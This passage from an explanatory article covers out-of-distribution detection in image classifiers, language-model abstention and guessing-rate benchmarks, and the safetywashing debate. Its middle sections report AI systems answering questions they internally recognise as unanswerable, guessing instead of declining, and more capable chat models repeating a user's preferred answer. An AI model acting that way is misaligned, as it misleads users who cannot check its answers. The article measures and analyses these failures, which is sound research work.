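The unknown test images came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the networks had not simply memorised the outliers. A classifier of house numbers got better at detecting emojis after training on photographs of natural scenes. But the outliers had to be realistic and varied. When they were known images with added noise, the network learned only to recognise the noise. Using images from a generative network as outliers raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while using real images raised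 it to 97.2%. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped, probably because ten classes offer too little variety.

*OpenOOD v1.5* applies a stricter rule that no class may appear in both the training outliers and the unknown test images. It compares outlier exposure with MSP on an ordinary network.

| Known data | Accuracy, ordinary → exposed (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
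|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 → 94.6 | 88.0 → 94.8 | 90.7 → 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 80.3 → 88.3 | 77.8 → 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4 → 85.8 | 83.3 → 84.8 | 90.1 → 89.0 |

Outlier exposure improved detection on both CIFAR datasets by 4 to 8 points while accuracy fell by about half a point, so higher accuracy cannot explain the gains. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the near-OOD gain was only 1.5 points, and far-OOD detection got slightly worse, ending almost five points below ASH.

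Part of the large CIFAR-100 gain also comes from the choice of outliers. The outliers came from ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets, TinyImageNet, contains other ImageNet classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* concludes that outlier data helps mainly when the unknown images resemble it.

Poorly chosen outliers can lower a classifier's accuracy. In the 2022 edition, Yang and colleagues used the whole TinyImageNet training set, which includes some objects from the known classes. The network was therefore trained to give confident predictions for some pictures and uncertain ones for similar pictures, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary network. The method was also not tuned for such data. *OpenOOD v1.5* does not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet, because with 1,000 known classes it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with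 the unknown test images.

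## Do language models that know more also recognise better what they do not know?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. They can therefore produce a fluent answer to almost any question, including those they cannot answer correctly. For a language model, the counterpart of flagging an unfamiliar image is declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, or answering with low stated confidence.

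### An unknown fact is not an unknown class

The analogy with image classifiers partly holds. A developer can get a confidence score from a language model and withhold answers that score below a threshold. As with image classifiers, raising the threshold blocks more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

Language models and image classifiers face different kinds of unknowns. A picture of an unlisted class has no correct label and often looks different from the training pictures. A question about an obscure chemist's year of birth has a correct answer, and may differ from a question about Marie Curie only in the name. A detector that looks for unusual inputs therefore has little evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. The closest counterpart in image classification is failure detection.

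Researchers decide in advance which classes are unknown in an image benchmark, but which factual questions are unknown depends on the language model. As a model learns more, fewer questions are unknown to it, so two models' scores for handling the unknown are usually based on different questions.

A third difference is that a chatbot uses words to decline a question. Its developers can train it to decline more or less readily without changing what it knows.

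Some questions are closer to an unknown class because no direct answer would be right. Examples include a question about why a king who never existed gave up his throne and a problem that leaves out a number needed for a calculation. A model could be good at spotting these questions but poor at spotting gaps in its own knowledge, or the reverse.

### Self-assessment, scale and reasoning

Early evidence suggested that self-assessment improves with model size. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that the answer was true. These estimates improved with scale, and improved further when they showed the model several of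 its own attempts before it judged one.

They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability of answering a question correctly. This is closer to OOD detection because the prediction is based on the question alone, not on any particular answer. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

Later results on abstention were less encouraging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models are explicitly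 trained on.

These findings are compatible because Kadavath and colleagues asked models for a probability, whereas *AbstentionBench* tested whether models declined to answer. A model may contain the information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models, which internally distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

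*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) tries to close a similar gap with a training method called ESMA. ESMA asks the model each question directly and also asks whether it knows the answer. In one example, the original model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when asked the second way. In another, it said it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After ESMA training, the model was consistent in both cases. These are selected examples, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

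### Two ways to count wrong answers

The broadest data on recent models come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that gives a higher score for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. An AI agent wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions covered business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

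A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is a guessing rate, which covers only the questions the model did not get right:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The firm also publishes a net score from −100 to 100. The figures match the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If a model has probability p of being right, answering changes its expected score by p − (1 − p), so guessing raises its expected score only when p is above one half. Under plain accuracy, guessing never lowers the score.

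When the test came out in November 2025, only three leading models had a net score above zero. Every model below zero would have scored higher by declining every question.

We cannot tell from accuracy alone how well a language model recognises what it does not know. In the original paper, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's guessing rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

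The two measures can also give opposite answers about progress. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

share wrong = guessing rate × (1 − accuracy)

The share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly falls as it knows more, even if it is no better at declining to answer when it does not know. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 as the most accurate model, with 65% accuracy and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 43. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. That is about 63% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its guessing rate.

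| Most accurate model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong, all questions (%) | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65 | 22 | 63 |

Over nine months, the share of questions that the most accurate model answered wrongly fell by almost half. But when that model did not know the right answer, it was about as likely as before to give a wrong one. The share fell because the model knew more, just as an image classifier's AUROC can rise because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on known classes.

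### Accuracy and guessing across 250 configurations

Two models are too few to establish a trend. The March 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* include both measures for about 250 configurations, with a model counted once for each setting. Accuracy ranged from under 1% to 56%.

How much a model knows barely predicts how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Across all configurations, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and guessing rate is only about −0.1. The 50 most accurate configurations had an average guessing rate of 75%, compared with 81% for the 50 least accurate.

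Accuracy correlates much more strongly with the other measures, at about −0.6 with the share of all questions answered wrongly and about 0.8 with the net score. Much of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined, because correct answers count directly towards the net score and leave fewer questions to get wrong.

The configurations are not independent, and many come from the same few developers. But the rankings in later months also show little connection between how much a model knows and how often it declines to answer. In April, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest guessing rate, at 17%. In August, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%.

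### Why coverage matters

MiniCPM5-1B's result reflects a weakness in the guessing rate, which a model can lower by refusing more often, whether or not it refuses the questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its guessing rate is 100%, because it answered the other 40 wrongly and refused none. If it now refuses half the questions at random, it will get about 30 right and 20 wrong. The guessing rate drops to 29%, or 20 of the 70 questions it didn't answer correctly, although the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

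We can detect this using coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and precision, the share of those answers that are correct. Random refusal lowers coverage but leaves precision at 60%. The table gives both for some of the March configurations, calculated from accuracy and guessing rate, with partial answers counted as not answered.

| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | Guessing rate (%) | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Net score |
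|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.9 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 2.6 | −31.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 13.7 | 24.7 | 35.0 | 39.1 | −7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 27.5 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 42.8 | −9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 40.7 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 47.7 | −4.0 |
| GLM-4.6, reasoning | 27.3 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 28.3 | −41.7 |
| GLM-5, reasoning | 26.9 | 34.0 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
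| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 55.9 | 90.9 | 96.0 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 49.9 | 77.6 | 71.2 | 32.9 |

Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, had the fifth-lowest guessing rate of all, but fewer than 3% of its answers were right.

Opus, the most capable of the three Claude 4.5 models, had three times the accuracy and three times the guessing rate of Haiku, the least capable. It also answered more than twice as many questions, and a larger share of its answers were correct. Its developers may simply have given it a lower threshold for answering, so its higher guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean that it is far worse at recognising its limits.

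The guessing rate resembles an image detector's false positive rate, measured at whatever threshold each developer chose. FPR95 makes detectors comparable by setting every threshold by the same rule. The language model test has no equivalent, because it cannot show whether a model would have correctly answered the questions it declined.

### Better judgement with the same knowledge

Pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy give clearer evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 18.4 percentage points more of the questions than Gemini 3 Pro did. Its wrong answers fell by 17.8 points, but its correct answers fell by only 0.7. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined that many more questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 10.7 points. The newer model therefore declined mainly questions it would probably have got wrong.

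GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows an even larger change. GLM-4.6 answered nearly all of the questions and GLM-5 only about half, but the two had almost the same accuracy.

These results are the nearest equivalents to a fixed-model gain in image classification. The comparison is looser because the newer models may have learned some facts and lost others, and Google and Z.ai surely changed more than how often the models decline to answer. Still, the results show that abstention can improve a great deal without any overall gain in recall.

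### More reasoning, more guesses

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training harms abstention. In the March results, switching reasoning on had mixed effects in models that can run with or without it. The guessing rate fell for six of seven Claude models and for all four DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 models with both settings, but it rose for both Hermes 4 models, from 80% to about 95%.

The pattern was more consistent among models that were already reasoning. Excluding settings with minimal or no reasoning, 11 models appear at two or more levels of effort, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Pro. All 11 had a higher guessing rate at higher effort.

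This doesn't necessarily mean that their judgement got worse. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 76% at low effort to 82% at high effort.

| GPT-5 | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Partial or declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 37.4 | 47.5 | 15.1 |
| High effort | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 |

At high effort, GPT-5 answered 4.5 percentage points more of the questions. Correct answers rose by 3.2 points and incorrect ones by 1.3, so about seven in ten of the net additional answers were right, well above its overall precision of about 45%. The guessing rate rose partly because the questions GPT-5 newly answered correctly no longer counted in the denominator.

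The comparison with *AbstentionBench* is also indirect. *AbstentionBench* tested the effect of training a model to reason, using questions with false premises or missing information. The March data come from switching reasoning on in a finished model and asking factual questions with definite answers, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier result.

### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores are not comparable with those from the original version. Models did about equally well on the published and private questions, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the rankings.

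The leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but Astra's guessing rate was 59%. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the three highest net scores as of early November. The missing values follow from the formulas above, so they are approximate.

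| Model | Net score | Accuracy (%) | Guessing rate (%) | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 54 | 59 | 11 | 63 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 48 | 65 | 50 | 83 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 46 | 68 | 69 | 90 | 76 |

Carbon came first although it was the least accurate of the three. It answered fewer questions, but it was wrong on only about 5% of all questions, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1. Carbon may be the better model for a user who cannot check the answers, while a user who can might prefer Fable 5.1 for its additional correct answers.

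The more accurate models in the table also guess more, but this could be due solely to how the models were selected, because a less accurate model can reach the top three only if it guesses less. The March data, which include models of every rank, do not show this pattern.

Argon's 4% needs the same caution as MiniCPM5-1B's 1%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. It may recognise what it does not know better than Carbon does, or it may decline to answer more readily.

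Researchers could compare models more fairly by having each one answer every question and state its confidence. They could then compare the models' error rates at each level of coverage, as risk-coverage curves do for image classifiers. This is practical because HLE-Diamond, another test the firm runs, already has models give a confidence score with each answer. A model that knows more would still make fewer errors overall, so researchers would also have to account for accuracy, for instance by measuring each model's AUROC for failure detection.

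## Is better out-of-distribution detection safety progress or capability progress?

Developers already want more accurate classifiers because accuracy makes them useful. If detection improves only because accuracy rises, the improvement is real, but it would have happened without safety research. Whether work on detection counts as safety progress therefore depends on how much detection would have improved through ordinary development.

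Researchers call an improvement in safety beyond that default differential safety progress. For detection, one can write it as

differential gain = change in AUROC − β × change in accuracy

where β is the number of AUROC points that normally come with one point of accuracy. Suppose β is 0.5. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of AUROC has a differential gain of zero. A method that adds two points of AUROC and leaves accuracy alone has a gain of two.

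### Anomaly detection on the safety agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It placed anomaly detection, a broad term for flagging unusual inputs or behaviour, under monitoring. Organisations that run hazardous systems need early warnings, and people who misuse AI have reason to try new strategies because familiar ones are easier to block.

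They don't mention a link with accuracy when they discuss anomaly detection, although such a link bears on their definition of the field. They focus on problems that greater capabilities can be expected to make worse, or that will otherwise become harder within the decade. Detection that improves along with the classifier doesn't fit the first description. Detecting misuse may fit the second, because malicious users could use better models to evade detection. But image benchmarks hardly test this, since nobody chose the photographs of birds or plants outside the classifier's classes to evade a particular detector.

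In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that greater general capability has mixed effects on safety, because a more capable model may have fewer accidents but can also do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They call a capability gain that comes as a side effect of safety work a "capabilities externality". They recommend showing that a method improves the balance between safety and general capability by measuring its effect on both a safety metric, such as AUROC, and a correlate of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy.

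Their worked example is anomaly detection. They plot detection performance against accuracy for ImageNet models and report that the two are correlated for ordinary models, but that some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. They therefore consider detection a promising area for safety research despite the correlation. In their view, a method that only moves a model along the ordinary trend makes it no safer than it would have been by default.

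Hendrycks and Mazeika also used a questionnaire about risks and side effects to assess outlier exposure, which they had helped to develop. They judged that it mostly does not affect general capabilities, and later tests, in which it slightly lowered accuracy, support this. The main exception they considered was active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Better anomaly detectors could speed this up, though Hendrycks and Mazeika did not consider active learning very powerful at the time. They also noted that anomaly detectors could help totalitarian regimes, so a method can do harm even if it does not improve accuracy.

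### A capability score for each model

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extended the question from methods to benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. A benchmark makes this easy if models score higher on it simply by being more capable. To find such benchmarks, they used the following procedure:

1. Collect many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
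2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, called the first principal component.
4. Compute each model's capability score from those weights.
5. Calculate the rank correlation, across models, between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer.

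If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the capability score is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

Across 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, this one component accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. For vision models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy instead.

They write correlations as percentages, with 100% for a coefficient of 1, and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The correlation for chat models was 81.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. It was −66.8% on a test of sycophancy, so the more capable models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred.

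The vision results are the closest to OOD detection.

| Vision measure | What it tests | Correlation with accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Predicted probabilities against the true labels | 98.5 |
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9 |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence against the share of correct labels | 15.2 |
| PGD | Accuracy on images altered to fool the network | −41.8 |

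The choice of models affects these figures. For PGD, Ren and colleagues used networks trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Training against a stronger attack usually makes a network more robust but less accurate, so we would expect a negative correlation in such a sample. But among the adversarially trained networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study, accuracy and OOD detection had an almost perfect positive correlation. The sign of the correlation depends on how attack strength affects the property being compared with accuracy, and neither figure may hold for ordinary networks.

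### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Both the Brier score and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error are common measures of calibration, yet one follows accuracy almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. The reason is easiest to see in a simple version of the Brier score that uses only the confidence c in the predicted class. It is the average squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If a(c) is the share of correct labels among images with confidence c, then

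Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second, the refinement term, is small for a highly accurate classifier. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing models, because a model can improve its score just by becoming more accurate. They recommend the RMS calibration error instead.

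Three invented classifiers show what this choice gains and what it loses. Lower is better for all the measures in the last three columns.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% on every image | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 80% on every image | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 100% when right, 20% when wrong | 0 | 0.016 | 13 |

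B is worse calibrated than A but has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate, which is the problem Ren and colleagues describe. But C is no more accurate than A, and its refinement term is zero because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. C has the worst RMS error of the three, although only its confidence could warn a user of a mistake. A score without the refinement term therefore leaves out failure detection as well as accuracy.

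A metric that barely correlates with capability can still be easy to game. The guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' test of language models is almost unrelated to accuracy, but a model can lower it by refusing questions at random, just as a classifier can reach zero RMS calibration error by always stating its average accuracy.

The 15.2% figure is also imprecise. *Safetywashing* gives the number of vision models in the calibration test as 44 in one place but lists 27 in another. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −15% to 43% with 44 models, and from −24% to 50% with 27. Results for chat models vary too. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation for RMS error was 47.9%, above the 40% limit for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, which rescales the logits to make confidence match accuracy better. That is a large change, although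 Ren and colleagues write that tuning did not significantly affect their results.

Even a precise figure for calibration would say little about OOD detection, to which Krumpl and colleagues found it only weakly related.

### What the safetywashing study left out

Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection. They list it with transparency and trojans (malicious behaviour hidden in a model) among the areas without well-established benchmarks. This reason is debatable for OOD detection, since they cite *OpenOOD v1.5*, an OOD detection benchmark, in the same discussion.

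Across 525 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and the AUROC of one detector, MSP. That is about as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation close to zero across 56 networks. By the 40% standard, OOD detection would therefore look much like another measure of capability in the first sample and like a separate property in the second.

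Ren and colleagues mention OOD detection when they ask whether research norms could prevent safetywashing. They note that researchers in this area commonly hold the model constant when comparing methods, which excludes gains from a better classifier. But they consider such norms weak, because if a popular metric rises with capability, developers will be under pressure to improve it by making models more capable. They cite research on corrupted images, where early metrics adjusted for a model's general accuracy but later work moved away from them.

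They give no example of this happening in OOD detection, but the undertrained baseline in open-set recognition makes the worry reasonable. Practice has since moved in the other direction in at least one respect, as the *OpenOOD* suites run many post-hoc detectors on the same networks. Using the same networks keeps differences between classifiers from distorting comparisons between detectors, but a company can still advertise a higher AUROC that came entirely from a larger model.

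### Would detection improve anyway?

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post by Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, concludes from the correlations that capability researchers can handle the safety problems that shrink as models become more capable, while safety researchers concentrate on those that will persist. The post adds that time and computing power for safety could be scarce if AI begins to automate AI research, and that using them on goals that amount to greater intelligence would then leave less for other safety problems.

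The 2022 results give this argument some support, because better training and a simpler score eliminated nearly all of the specialised open-set methods' lead. Much of the effort behind those methods went into an improvement that developers would have achieved anyway by making classifiers more accurate.

However, a correlation among past models isn't enough to support the argument. Detection must also keep improving as developers adopt new ways to raise accuracy, and MixUp, CutMix and recipes that combine such techniques have already raised accuracy without improving detection. A developer who chose the TorchVision 2 recipe on accuracy alone would have made detection much worse without noticing.

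A reader raised a general form of this objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, arguing that the correlation describes how AI has progressed so far and may be weak evidence about the benchmark itself. Newer models are more capable but may also include more safety measures, so the two could rise together for unrelated reasons. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by adding models with special safety training to the sample. A co-author of the study agreed that the figures depend on the models chosen and do not show causation, and suggested calculating them only among models built with the same mix of techniques.

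That advice doesn't settle which correlation to use for OOD detection. Detection improves steadily with accuracy among ResNets of different depths, but not among ResNets of the same depth trained with different recipes. The better correlation for forecasting depends on whether future accuracy gains will come from larger networks or new recipes.

Safety researchers can also work on cases where detection does not improve with accuracy. In Khoja's post, the ideal is training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that those properties improve without further effort. This is consistent with the post's advice to prefer benchmarks that are not correlated with capability, because researchers should work where the link is absent, and one way to succeed is to create it. AugMix is a modest example, because it made a ResNet-50 both more accurate and slightly better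 at detection. Finding a recipe that did the same at the accuracy of TorchVision 2 would contribute to safety, even though detection would then follow accuracy.

### How good detection has to be

We can't tell from a correlation between accuracy and detection whether detection ever becomes good enough. The pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, one of the more accurate networks in Müller and Hein's tests, still accepted 36.5% of unknown images with MSP and 21.0% with Mahalanobis++.

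Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines", where p is the probability of success:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has two. The network catches unknown images with 0.44 nines of reliability using MSP and 0.68 using Mahalanobis++. Neither reaches one nine, so a cautious user could not rely on either as the only safeguard. A detector this weak can still be useful as one of several layers of protection, but developers might also deploy a system sooner because it has one. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge the danger of a false sense of security, but in 2022 they thought a lack of serious safety work was the more common problem.

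The low level also weakens the case for waiting until accuracy rises far enough for MSP to catch up. Developers can switch to Mahalanobis++ now, on the network they already use.

### Methods and benchmarks need different tests

Mahalanobis++ also shows how the two approaches to differential progress can lead to different conclusions. Its results follow accuracy closely, so a benchmark that scored networks with it would count as highly correlated with capability. But switching from MSP to Mahalanobis++ improves detection without changing the model, which is the kind of improvement Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Ren and colleagues accept this distinction for the Brier score, which they think may be useful for comparing calibration techniques on one model. A high correlation is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between models, but not to dismiss gains on a fixed model.

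Correlation also leaves out the size of the effect. Another commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability. Scores could correlate perfectly with capability yet differ by only one point between the weakest and strongest models. A co-author of the paper largely agreed, and added that targeted safety methods would usually stand out on such a benchmark. For detection, this is a reason to report β, the AUROC gained per point of accuracy, along with the correlation.

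Pretraining is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it among the capability methods that also help safety. In Müller and Hein's results, pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection far more than the gain in accuracy would predict. By the formula for differential gain, most of that improvement counts as safety progress. But a network trained on about 21,000 classes has learned much that a test on 1,000 classes cannot measure. With a broader measure of capability, more of the improvement might count as capability progress. Post-hoc detectors avoid this difficulty because they don't change the classifier's abilities.

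Correlations also cannot show whether better detection on images helps with the hazards that put anomaly detection on the safety agenda, which include novel misuse, deception and unexpected goals in AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that studying small, measurable problems lets researchers quickly discard ideas that fail. That is a good reason to experiment with images, but a detector that separates fur seals from sea lions may not help spot a deceptive AI agent. Better detection on ImageNet with the model held fixed is clearly progress for image classifiers, but its value for those other hazards has yet to be shown.

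### Measuring what follows accuracy

Out-of-distribution detection can be worth measuring even if it is a poor target for safety research. Khoja's post distinguishes benchmarks that researchers try to optimise from "diagnostic" ones, which show whether a model has reached some threshold, and criticises only the first kind. A hospital choosing a classifier to identify diseases needs to know how often it will fail to flag an unfamiliar one, whatever the reason for its performance. Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring this, because equally accurate networks can differ widely in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

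*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar case for language models. It recommends publishing how often a model declines to answer alongside its accuracy, for each kind of problem. In its hypothetical example, two models are both 85% accurate, but one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. If accuracy counts only answered questions, the first would give about 81 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the second 51 right and 9 wrong. The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, but a leaderboard that listed only accuracy would show the models as equal.
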